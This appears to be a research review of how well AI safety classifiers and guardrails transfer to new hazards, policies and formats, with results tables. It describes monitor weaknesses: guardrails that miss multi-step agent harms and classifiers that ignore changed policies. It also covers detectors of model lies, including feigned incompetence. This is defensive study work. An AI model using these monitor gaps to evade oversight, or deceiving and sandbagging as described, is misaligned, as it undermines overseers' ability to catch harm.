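Models trained this way gave better verdicts both in one-token answers and when they wrote out their reasoning first. In the second case, the improvement was comparable to that from reinforcement learning on the reasoned verdicts themselves. The models' suspicion scores for harmless transcripts rose slightly but stayed well below the threshold.

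Data from a related task can also supplement a limited set of examples from the target task. Martin and Roger added increasing numbers of cyber conversations to a fixed number of agent transcripts. Performance was still improving when cyber examples outnumbered agent examples by 14 to 1. They had thought that such a lopsided mixture might produce little more than a cyber classifier.

A developer with a few expert-written examples of a new hazard and plenty of data on a related one could try the same approach. It is unclear how few examples would be enough. With 50,000 cyber conversations available, a ratio of 14 to 1 could mean as many as 3,500 agent transcripts, far more than experts are likely to write for an unfamiliar weapon.

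### Overflow under narrow and broad policies

After training on cyber harm alone, the classifier began flagging conversations about chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt covered only cyber harm.

Anthropic's original chemical constitution lists unrelated harms as permitted content, but the cyber policy doesn't. The cyber training labels therefore fit both a rule that flags harmful intent on any topic and a rule that flags it only on cyber topics, as in the two-feature example from domain-shift theory. The overflow to other kinds of harm suggests that the model moved towards the first rule.

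The policy's wording may also contribute. The cyber prompt published with the paper begins with "Block requests seeking to harm systems or people", which could be read as covering a poisoning. But the problem appeared after training, so the wording can't be the only cause.

Whether overflow is a fault depends on the policy. Suppose a service receives 100 harmful cyber requests and 400 requests for help with dangerous misinformation. Its classifier flags 80 of the cyber requests, 100 of the misinformation requests and 20 harmless requests.

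| | Policy forbids only cyber harm | Policy forbids all serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Precision | 40% | 90% |
| Recall | 80% | 36% |

Without overflow, precision under the narrow policy would be 80%. The extra flags could cause problems for a company that lets approved chemists discuss toxic agents but still wants to stop them from attacking computers. A company that runs a separate classifier for each hazard might also send flagged chemistry requests to cybersecurity reviewers.

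Under the broad policy, the same 100 extra flags count as hazard transfer. Such transfer would be most useful when a new kind of misuse appears before anyone has written a rule or collected examples. But the classifier in this example still misses three quarters of the misinformation requests. Nobody chose that level of protection, and a later round of training could change it without the developer noticing.

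### Sticking after the question changes

Martin and Roger tested whether the cyber-trained classifier would keep judging cyber harm when asked about something else. They gave it familiar cyber conversations with a new question, "Is the user French?", and it still gave positive verdicts for cyber harm.

During training, the cyber prompt always came with cyber conversations, which were always labelled by the same rule. A model that ignored the prompt and judged only the conversation would have had the same training loss as one that followed the prompt. *SingGuard* describes a similar shortcut, in which guardrails trained under a fixed policy link surface patterns in the content directly to a safety label.

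The same classifier gave useful verdicts on agent transcripts, where both the prompt and the data were new. It stuck when the data were familiar and only the prompt had changed. Sticking may therefore be a greater risk for a developer who revises the rules for an existing hazard than for one who writes a prompt for a new hazard.

Some ordinary checks would not reveal this problem. Martin and Roger found that performance did not change when they reworded the criteria or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0". They reasonably take this as evidence that the classifier did not depend on the exact wording, but a classifier that ignored its criteria would also pass the rewording test. Cyber training also did not reduce general instruction-following on IFEval, a benchmark that uses a program to check whether a model followed its instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.854 before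 training and 0.856 afterwards.

A more sensitive check changes the policy so that the correct verdict changes too. *LPG* reports one such experiment with text guardrails, in which researchers took content that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the policy, and counted how often a model changed its verdict to safe.

| Model | Verdicts that changed correctly |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, without guardrail training | 64% |
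| The same model, reasoning before it answers | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail that accepts written rules | 36% |

When the researchers deleted all the rules, the models labeled almost everything safe. DynaGuard's output therefore depends on whether it has a policy, but much less on which rules the policy contains. Reordering the rules also reduced its accuracy from 81.65% to 74.23%, while Qwen3-4B without reasoning lost less than 3 points. *LPG* concludes that fine-tuning eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

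*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from its tests of a guardrail called QwenGuard. When QwenGuard was given a photograph of a street and a multiple-choice question about how many cars were approaching, it returned a safety assessment. It averaged 36.0 on four general tests of image understanding, compared with 56.9 for a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size.

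### Teaching a classifier to follow its prompt

Martin and Roger reduced both overflow and sticking by following classification training with ordinary instruction training, in which the model learns to carry out many different requests. The model kept most of its improvement at classification. Instruction training probably helps because the instructions vary so much that the model can't do well by ignoring them.

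Mixing the classification and instruction-following data worked badly at first. An instruction-following answer in this data is about 4,000 tokens long, while a verdict is one token. When both are in the same training batch, the long answer contributes about 4,000 times as much to the loss, and the model gets much worse at classification. Training on all the verdicts first avoided this. The benefit of only 5,000 classification examples lasted through 200,000 instruction examples. The 235-billion-parameter model retained it much better than the smaller one. Multiplying the loss on the verdicts by 125 also helped.

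If instruction training removes overflow, it also removes the accidental protection that overflow provides against new hazards. In return, the developer should be able to extend the classifier's coverage by rewriting the prompt. This is a good tradeoff for hazards the developer has already identified, but it offers little protection against those nobody has thought to include.

Other researchers address the shortcut more directly by varying the policy during training. *SingGuard* pairs examples with different policies and recomputes the correct label for each pairing. An unsafe example can become safe if the developer narrows a rule or adds an exemption, and a safe one can become unsafe if the developer broadens a rule. *LPG* varies the list of rules in its own guardrail's training data and requires the model to name the rule behind each unsafe verdict.

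*PolicyShiftGuard* trains on pairs in which one policy forbids an image and another permits it. Part of the loss for each pair is

max(0, m − [s(forbidding policy) − s(permitting policy)])

where s is the score for an unsafe verdict and m is the required margin. This penalty is zero only when the score under the forbidding policy is higher by at least m. A model that ignores the policy gives the same score both times, so it always pays the full penalty.

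The resulting guardrail scored 72.1 out of 100 on pairs, where a model earns credit only for handling both policies correctly. The model it started from scored 4.8, and the best outside model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 50.6. But on policies held out from training, Gemini was more accurate overall, at 78.3% to the guardrail's 69.9%. Training on pairs taught the smaller model to respond to policy changes, but it still misjudged many images under unfamiliar policies.

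Changing the training algorithm may also reduce sticking, although the evidence is weaker. Piao and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on labelled answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts that the model generates itself. They trained a model on the strictest of five policies and tested it on all of them:

| | Score on the strictest policy | Score on the most permissive policy |
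|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.3 | 47.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 84.4 | 40.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 72.9 | 42.4 |

Reinforcement learning hurt performance on the permissive policy slightly less, but the model learned much less about the strict one. This comparison uses only 62 pairs of images. Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage in general ability. When Piao and colleagues applied it to QwenGuard's training data, the resulting model averaged 57.0 on the four general tests, about the same as the general-purpose Qwen model.

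### Whether the result extends to new hazards

Martin and Roger's main result concerns agents that do things nobody requested, not users seeking help with a new kind of weapon. Their appendices add results for agents and covert reasoning, but don't report recall for a cyber classifier on chemical requests or a chemical classifier on cyber requests. The closest evidence is overflow, which shows that some suspicion carries over from cyber to chemical harm even when the prompt doesn't call for it. A direct test would give the cyber-trained classifier a chemical policy and compare its recall with the untrained model's at the same false-positive rate.

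Before training, the scores were poorly calibrated on both test tasks. Afterwards, they were generally better balanced, with a wider gap between positive and negative cases. A threshold chosen in advance is therefore more likely to work on a new task, but AUC doesn't measure whether it does.

Performance also depended heavily on the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The best value varied with the mixture of training data. Developers normally choose it by testing several values on labelled examples, but they have no examples of a hazard that has not yet appeared, so they might choose a value that works well on cyber harm but poorly on the new hazard.

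The study covers few tasks, and Martin and Roger ran most of their experiments on Qwen3. In a preliminary test on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one-token training greatly improved the model's immediate verdicts but had only a small effect on those it gave after reasoning. The model is designed to reason first, and its immediate verdicts had been close to random or worse before training, so much of the large gain may have come from learning to answer without reasoning.

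A later study, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, including Roger, 2026), used a similar training method but found much weaker transfer. The researchers trained Google's Gemma 3 models to judge whether a model had lied. The lies came from 12 settings, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion or pretending to be bad at chess. The researchers trained the detectors on half of the lie types and tested them on the rest.

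AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types included in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others. If the others also started at 0.60, they gained 29% to 43% as much as they would have from direct training. This may overstate how well the training carried over, since the trained detectors barely beat prompted models on unfamiliar lies.

Combining several types of lie in the training data did not help detect other types. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples and was limited to the trained types. Transfer depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw with text characters also caught models that pretended to be bad at chess, since both involve false claims of inability. Training on factual lies did not help detect lies told during role-play.

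Hopkins and colleagues warn that harm classifiers may fail on new types of harm in the same way. But lies may be especially hard to classify, because a transcript doesn't always show what the model believed. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with fuller information. A request for ransomware, by contrast, usually contains most of the evidence needed to judge it. Still, both studies are consistent with classifiers transferring best between similar tasks, such as cyberattacks and sabotage by agents.

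Larger models often did better without any fine-tuning. With prompting alone, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 on the lies. A developer considering a fine-tuned classifier for an unfamiliar hazard should therefore compare it with both a larger prompted model and the small model it started from.

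## Guardrails tested on hazard categories removed from their training

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu measured hazard transfer by removing four hazards from a guardrail's training data, and found almost no loss in performance on three of them. Their guardrail, LEG, gives a verdict on each prompt and marks the words that justify it. It builds on DeBERTa, a language model pretrained on general text, and the version they used for this test has only 86 million parameters.

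### Three topics that transferred and one that did not

The training data came from WildGuardMix, which Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe in *WildGuard*. GPT-4 wrote most of the dataset's harmful prompts, which cover 13 risk topics and a group of other harms. Islam and Surdeanu picked four topics at random, deleted every training example on them, and trained a new copy of LEG on the rest.

| Topic removed | F1 with full training | F1 after removal | Harmful test prompts caught, before and after |
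|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 and 40 of 40 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 and 43 of 44 |
| Fraud | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 and 48 of 60 |
| Copyright | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 and 14 of 31 |

The counts in the last column are estimates based on the number of test prompts Rao and colleagues list for each topic. If each F1 covers only harmful prompts, precision is always 100% and F1 equals 2R/(1 + R), where R is recall. All eight scores then correspond to whole numbers of prompts, so the researchers probably calculated them this way. A classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on such a test. Islam and Surdeanu don't report a false-positive rate for the retrained guardrail, so it may have kept its recall partly by flagging harmless prompts more often.

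The copyright F1 of 62.2 means a recall of about 45%, down from 77%, so the guardrail missed more than half of the copyright prompts. The paper still calls this score reasonable for an unseen topic.

### Why copyright may be different

Violent requests usually mention violence, but a copyright violation can be a polite request for the full text of a novel. That request is harmless if the novel is *Pride and Prejudice* and may be unlawful if it is a recent bestseller. The harm depends on who owns the work, which a classifier can't learn from examples of hate speech or cyberattacks.

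LEG's explanations support this account. Even with copyright in the training data, its F1 for marking harmful words was 47.7 on copyright, compared with at least 67.6 on every other topic. The harm in copyright cases seems hard to locate in particular words.

Other features of the data may have contributed. About 70% of the copyright test prompts were jailbreak attempts, compared with roughly half for the other three topics. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) notes that WildGuard published no definition of a copyright violation, though it published none for violence either. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) left copyright out of a safety test because even fully safety-trained chat models did badly on it, probably because they lacked good training examples.

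Other hazards may resemble copyright in this respect. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested published guardrails on categories from Instagram's policy and found an average F1 of 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Whether a profile misrepresents someone depends on who runs it, which the text may not show. Politely worded weapons requests may also resemble copyright more than violence, because their danger lies in their technical content.

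### Other explanations for the three successes

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learned general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than memorizing words tied to each topic, but the experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations.

Closely related topics stayed in the training data. After the researchers removed "false or misleading information", about 1,500 examples of "material harm by misinformation" remained. They also kept hate speech, cyberattacks and "encouraging unethical or unsafe actions", which overlap with violence and fraud. In total, about three quarters of the synthetic harmful examples remained. WildGuardMix also contains about 3,000 harmful prompts from real conversations and older datasets. The published topic counts cover only synthetic prompts, so some of these other prompts may involve violence or fraud and may not have been removed.

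GPT-4 wrote the prompts for every topic, using one set of instructions for harmful prompts and another for harmless ones. LEG could therefore have learned a difference in style that carried over to the removed topics, though the copyright result suggests that style alone was not enough.

DeBERTa's pretraining probably helped as well. Its pretraining text included descriptions of violence and fraud, so these categories were missing only from LEG's training. Developers can still benefit from pretraining in this way, but it would help less with a hazard that rarely appears in ordinary text.

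LEG may also have relied on words that several topics share, such as "kill" and "steal". When Islam and Surdeanu hid the three words that LEG marked most confidently as unsafe, its F1 fell from 87.1 to 77.0 on WildGuardMix and from 83.6 to 46.9 on AEGIS 2.0, a dataset LEG had not trained on. This is only weak evidence that LEG relied on the words themselves, because hiding "kill" often removes the harmful meaning too.

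The test sets are small. A guardrail that catches 40 out of 40 violent prompts could still have a true miss rate of 7%, and 60 fraud prompts are too few to rule out a ten-point fall in recall. The copyright loss is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance. But transfer failed on one of only four topics tested, so the share of all topics on which it fails could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 80%.

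### False alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words

Islam and Surdeanu also tested fully trained versions of LEG on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words innocently. One asks how to kill a Python process, meaning how to stop a computer program. The false-positive rate depended heavily on the training set:

| Training set | LEG, 86 million parameters | LEG, 304 million parameters |
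|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 40.0% | 22.0% |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6% | 1.6% |
| ToxicChat | 6.8% | 11.2% |

WildGuardMix had an advantage on this test. Rao and colleagues had asked GPT-4 for harmless training prompts of the same ten types that XSTest uses, so LEG was trained on hard negatives very similar to those in the test. A developer can't write hard negatives for a hazard that nobody has thought of yet. A guardrail that wrongly flags 40% of hard negatives would also flag many prompts about new hazards by accident.

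### Removing a dataset and removing a whole category

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures how much training on a related dataset can help. It trained a probe on activations from Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B to recognize three kinds of malicious input: plainly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and indirect injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads). The test held out either one dataset at a time or every dataset in a category.

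| Test category | Accuracy with one dataset held out | Accuracy with the whole category held out |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless inputs | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The two datasets of harmful requests produce similar activations, so training on one helped the probe with the other. The related topics left in WildGuardMix may have helped in the same way. But these categories are mostly ways of attacking a model, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe transfers from one hazard, such as fraud, to another.

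The same study applied two published injection detectors to plainly harmful requests. One caught none of them and flagged 4.2% of harmless inputs. The other caught 99.8% but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs.

Testing a classifier on a different dataset can lower its performance more than removing a topic from its training. *False Sense of Security* (2025) trained probes that classified at least 98.8% of familiar data correctly but caught only 0% to 42% of harmful requests in two other datasets. In *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026), a detector of harmful memes had a macro-F1 of 80.8 on its own dataset and below 50 on two others. Sources, wording and labelling rules can all differ between datasets, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a new hazard. But they suggest that LEG might have done worse if its unseen topics had also come from an unfamiliar source.

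*SafeVision* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It tested an image guardrail on eight categories missing from the guardrail's training data, including guns, gambling and cults. The guardrail performed about as well as general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and much better than other specialized guardrails. Each model received a written policy and four text examples, so the test partly measured how well models apply a written policy to new categories.

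### A robot guard and two newly invented hazards

*EnvTrap* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard for robots on hazards absent from its training. The guard is a fine-tuned vision-language model that receives a camera image and the robot's next planned action, and blocks the action if it predicts a dangerous result. Its training covered seven kinds of hazard, such as pulling out a book that supports a heavy object. On unfamiliar scenes with the same seven kinds of hazard, the rate of hazardous outcomes was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than on the whole benchmark.

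The researchers then asked GPT-5 to invent new hazards without showing it their list. They kept two: an object that falls when the robot opens a drawer, and an object in the path of a swinging door. They ran three robot-control models in simulation, with and without the unchanged guard.

| Average over the three control models | Original benchmark | Two new hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous outcomes, no guard | 84.8% | 84.2% |
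| Hazardous outcomes, with guard | 7.6% | 24.2% |
| Safe tasks completed, no guard | 87.1% | 63.3% |
| Safe tasks completed, with guard | 81.2% | 55.8% |

The guard prevented most accidents involving the new hazards, but about three times as many still happened as on the original benchmark. It also stopped the robots from completing some safe tasks, to a similar extent in both settings.

The new-hazard figures come from 120 trials of only two situations. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one of them, the swinging door, shares a mechanism with one of the seven training hazards. They pool the results for the two hazards, so the guard's performance on the less familiar one, the drawer, could be much worse than its average. If all 29 remaining accidents involved the drawer, nearly half of its 60 trials ended in an accident despite the guard.

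### When the format changes

Guardrails can also miss familiar kinds of harm when a request arrives in an unfamiliar form. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, built 2,653 harmful tasks for AI agents that operate computers. Each task consists of several steps that look legitimate individually but cause harm together, for example by stealing data or destroying files. The researchers gave four guardrails either the first step or the full sequence of instructions:

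| Guardrail | Flagged from the first step | Flagged from all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 4.11% | 27.03% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion | 2.30% | 16.59% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4 billion | 1.36% | 15.30% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 0.87% | 16.21% |

The low figures for the first step are expected, because that step often contains little sign of harm. All the steps together do show the harm, but the guardrails still missed at least 73% of the tasks when given all of them. Model size made almost no difference within the Qwen3Guard family, so Feng and colleagues attribute the failures to the training data. Format may not be the only cause, since some of the harms, such as deliberately exhausting computing resources, may also be rare in data from ordinary chats.

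Pham and colleagues reduced this kind of failure by training UniGuard on rewritten safety cases, including logs of single agents and of several agents working together. Besides the usual classification loss, they used a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of the same case in different formats. For an example i and another version p of the same case, the loss is

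−log [exp(s(i, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, a)/τ)]

where s measures the similarity of two representations, the sum covers p and the other examples a in the comparison, and τ is a constant, here 0.07. The loss is small when the two versions are much more similar to each other than to other cases.

A further penalty applies when the model's confidence in a verdict differs from the average probability it gives the correct label on other versions of the case. Overconfidence costs twice as much as underconfidence. The researchers tested each addition on ATBench, a set of agent logs whose layout did not appear in training:

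| Training of the 0.6-billion-parameter model | F1 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3Guard | 9.83 | 49.20 |
| Classification loss on the multi-format data | 46.67 | 38.59 |
| With the contrastive loss | 65.99 | 26.44 |
| With the contrastive loss and confidence penalty | 66.40 | 7.93 |

Training on the new formats accounts for most of the gain in F1, and the contrastive loss accounts for most of the rest. F1 on ordinary prompts and answers fell by only 0.35 points on average. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 66.82 on ATBench, so model size again made little difference.

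Removing single-agent logs from the training data lowered F1 on ATBench only to 62.35. However, the data still included multi-agent logs, which are a close substitute, much like the related topics left in WildGuardMix. The generated logs also include failures that can't occur in a single prompt, such as an agent acting without approval, so the model was trained on some new hazards as well as new formats.

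## General-purpose guardrails applied to a financial-services policy

Some guardrails read their policy from the prompt, so a bank could in principle extend one to insider trading by writing a new rule. In *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works by giving published guardrails a financial-services policy and comparing them with general-purpose chat models that had no guardrail training. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.77 on a familiar safety policy but 0.65 on the financial one, where the Llama chat model of the same size scored 0.81.

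### How a guardrail reads a policy

Llama Guard, which Meta introduced in 2023, takes a prompt that lists forbidden categories and their definitions, followed by the text to judge. Developers can replace the definitions when they use the model. During training, Meta randomly dropped categories from the list and shuffled their numbers, but all the categories came from one fixed set.

Later guardrails differ in how much of the policy they process at once. Llama Guard 3 takes the whole list of categories and returns a verdict with the numbers of any that were violated. Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian take one definition at a time and return yes or no, so a policy with eight categories requires eight runs. Liu and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if ShieldGemma returned "yes" for any category, so each extra category adds another chance of a false alarm.

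OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning about the policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes an internal test that gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded on 46.3% of items, compared with 32.5% for the gpt-oss model it was fine-tuned from. Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally, reached 52.2%. Specialized training can therefore improve how accurately a model applies policies, but even Safety Reasoner got at least one label wrong on nearly half of the items. OpenAI also warns that the written reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy.

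Developers don't have to write every policy themselves. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI released ready-made policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

Two newer guardrails are much smaller and give numerical scores. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, from August 2026, presents a 3-billion-parameter model that takes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. Its score is

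P("yes") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. PolicyLM, from the company Musubi, has 1.7 billion parameters. It reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass, according to Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*.

### The financial test

Liu and colleagues used Aegis 2.0 for the familiar policy. This NVIDIA dataset has 12 main categories, including violence, illegal weapons and privacy. Its human-written prompts come from older collections of chatbot conversations, jailbreaks and red-teaming attempts. After removing duplicates and invalid prompts, the researchers had 24,096 training examples and 1,964 test examples.

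The paper calls this policy "seen" because its categories follow a list that many guardrail developers use, published by the industry group MLCommons. The label fits Llama Guard 3 better than the others. Google trained ShieldGemma on only four kinds of harm, and IBM based Granite Guardian on its own catalogue of risks.

The FinancialRisk dataset has 2,333 test prompts and a policy with eight categories. Some categories, such as financial misconduct and lack of impartiality, are specific to finance. Others, such as defamation and the exposure of personal information, also appear in general policies. The dataset's creators developed the categories by red-teaming AI systems that answer open-ended financial questions.

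In each test, the researchers put the relevant categories and definitions in the model's prompt. Each guardrail in this table appears directly above its general-purpose counterpart:

| Model | F1, Aegis | F1, financial | Recall, Aegis | Recall, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
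| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Granite Guardian, 8 billion | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Granite 3.1, 8 billion | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

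In four of the five pairs, the general-purpose model did better on the financial policy. The smallest Llama model was the exception. It flagged nearly everything, so it caught 98% of the unsafe prompts, but only 38% of its flags were correct.

Granite Guardian's recall fell from 90% to 74%, but its F1 fell by only 2 points because its precision rose from 80% to 96%. A bank that looked only at F1 would not see that the guardrail's miss rate had risen from 10% to 26%.

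### A new hazard, a new definition or a different mix

The two test sets contain different shares of unsafe prompts, roughly 57% in Aegis and 38% in the financial set. These estimates are the smallest Llama model's precision on each set. The model flagged nearly everything, so its precision is close to the share of prompts that are unsafe.

The lower share of unsafe prompts reduces F1 by itself. Of 1,000 Aegis prompts, about 570 would be unsafe. The larger Llama Guard 3 would catch about 376 of them and raise about 28 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 6.6%. If only 380 of the 1,000 prompts were unsafe, the same recall and false-positive rate would give 251 catches and 41 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.75. The lower share therefore explains roughly 2 of the 12 F1 points that Llama Guard lost.

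Most of the remaining loss comes from lower recall, which doesn't depend on the share of unsafe prompts. The financial prompts may be harder to recognize, since four of the five general-purpose models also lost recall. But in every pair the guardrail lost more, by 4 to 14 points. The difference was smallest for the larger Llama Guard 3, whose recall fell by 11 points while its counterpart's fell by 7. That guardrail was already behind on the familiar policy, with an F1 of 0.77 to the chat model's 0.83, so only part of its 16-point deficit on the financial policy is a failure to transfer.

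The guardrails also usually had higher thresholds, in effect, than their counterparts. They flagged fewer prompts and were right more often when they did. On the financial set, the larger Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless prompts, compared with about 14% for the Llama chat model. These rates are also estimates from the share of unsafe prompts. A lower threshold might recover some of the guardrail's recall, but Liu and colleagues don't report a measure such as AUC that would show how much.

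The miss rates for individual categories help to separate a new hazard from a new definition of harm:

| Financial policy category | Missed by Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | Missed by Llama 3.1 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual narrative | 74% | 29% |
| Inappropriate language | 73% | 0% |
| Financial services impartiality | 63% | 39% |
| Confidential disclosure | 61% | 30% |
| Defamation | 47% | 0% |
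| Financial services misconduct | 29% | 2% |
| Personal information | 23% | 13% |
| Social-media headline risk | 20% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that guardrails perform worst on policies that differ most from their training. The averages across the models they compared broadly support this, with miss rates of 57% for impartiality and 17% for personal information. But an unfamiliar subject can't explain the whole pattern. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer cases of financial misconduct than of defamation, which is on the MLCommons list. On Do-Not-Answer, a general set of 939 prompts that chatbots should refuse, it missed 74% of those labelled hate speech, also an MLCommons category, but only 8% of those about illegal activity.

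A difference in definitions fits these results better. A financial company may forbid language much milder than the abuse Llama Guard was trained to flag. An opinion about a company's shares may be acceptable in ordinary conversation but break a bank's rule on impartiality. False alarms were also concentrated in impartiality and misconduct. The larger ShieldGemma assigned all 146 of its false alarms to impartiality while missing 32% of the real violations in that category. It evidently connected the prompts with the rule but often misclassified which ones broke it.

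*Poly-Guard* is a second test of guardrails on finance. It uses more than 1,000 rules extracted from over 150 policy documents in eight domains. For each rule, a language model with few safety restrictions wrote examples that broke it, then rewrote them as harmless examples on the same topic. The finance rules draw on documents from regulators and the US Treasury, and their subjects include fraud, insider trading and money laundering. Safe and unsafe examples are balanced, so differences in their proportions should not distort comparisons between domains.

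| Guardrail | F1, cybersecurity | F1, finance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| WildGuard | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Granite Guardian, 3 billion | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Llama Guard 3 caught 70% of the harmful cybersecurity examples and, judging from its F1 and recall, flagged only about 1% of the harmless ones. In finance, it caught 49% of the harmful examples and flagged about the same share of the harmless ones, so it did no better than guessing. Each harmful example has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, so a guardrail can separate the two only if it distinguishes forbidden financial conduct from permitted conduct.

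Granite Guardian did well on finance in both studies. IBM's broader catalogue of risks may have helped, but neither study tests this. ShieldGemma's F1 was 0.02 in *Poly-Guard* but 0.70 in the study by Liu and colleagues. Differences in the examples or prompts could explain the gap, so a guardrail's score on one financial test may not hold for a company's own policy.

### Changing the policy during training

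Liu and colleagues suspected that guardrails memorize the policy they were trained on, a form of the sticking that Martin and Roger found in their cyber classifier. To address this, Liu's team used augmented policy training, which adds one copy of each of the 24,096 Aegis training examples, with the same text to judge but a policy changed in one of two ways.

The first is category deletion, which removes one to five categories at random and renumbers the rest, much as Meta did when training the original Llama Guard. For example, a question about injecting drugs violates category 5 of the original policy. If the deletion removes two earlier categories, the correct answer becomes category 3, and a model that has memorized the old numbers gets it wrong. Every unsafe example keeps at least one category that it violates, so its overall label is still unsafe. The researchers applied this method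 to 16,344 examples.

The second is guideline editing, which turns a safe example into an unsafe one by changing the rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tightened the definition of the closest existing category, or added a new category if none was close enough. One safe example was a question about whether it would be fine for humans to eat any animal. Claude added a category on the ethical treatment of animals, which made the question unsafe under the new policy. Claude left clearly innocent examples alone. Of the 7,752 edited examples, 4,788 received a new category.

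The researchers fine-tuned two small chat models on the original Aegis data and, separately, on the augmented data:

| Model and training | F1, Aegis | Precision, financial | Recall, financial | F1, financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion, untuned | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Augmented policy training | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
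| Gemma 2, 2 billion, untuned | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Augmented policy training | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Gemma's F1 on the financial policy fell from 0.81 to 0.75 after ordinary fine-tuning on another policy. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison of published guardrails because the starting model is the same. Llama improved, but only because it had been flagging nearly everything before fine-tuning.

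Ordinary fine-tuning did more damage when the models had to name the violated category. Llama's F1 on this task was 0.80 on Aegis afterward, but its F1 on the financial policy fell from 0.19 to 0.02. The model had probably learned what each category number meant in Aegis and applied those meanings to the financial policy. With augmented training, its F1 on the financial policy was 0.39.

For Llama, the improvement came from the changes to the policy. Adding exact duplicates of the training examples without changing the policy lowered its F1 on the financial policy from 0.71 to 0.67. Deleting categories alone gave an F1 of 0.77. Editing guidelines alone gave 0.67, because the model caught every unsafe prompt but half of its flags were wrong. Doing both gave 0.83, the same as the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian but below the untuned Granite chat model's 0.86.

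The result for Gemma is much weaker. With augmented training, its F1 only returned to about its original level. It caught 81% of the unsafe financial prompts instead of 72%, but its false-positive rate rose from roughly 3% to 12%. Its recall on Do-Not-Answer was 57%, compared with 64% after ordinary fine-tuning and 74% with no fine-tuning. Llama improved, but its false-positive rate also rose, from below 1% after ordinary fine-tuning to about 5%, which would be too high for most general traffic.

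The financial policy was not completely new to the developers either. During development, they checked their models on 800 other examples from the same financial dataset, which they could not have done for a hazard they had not foreseen.

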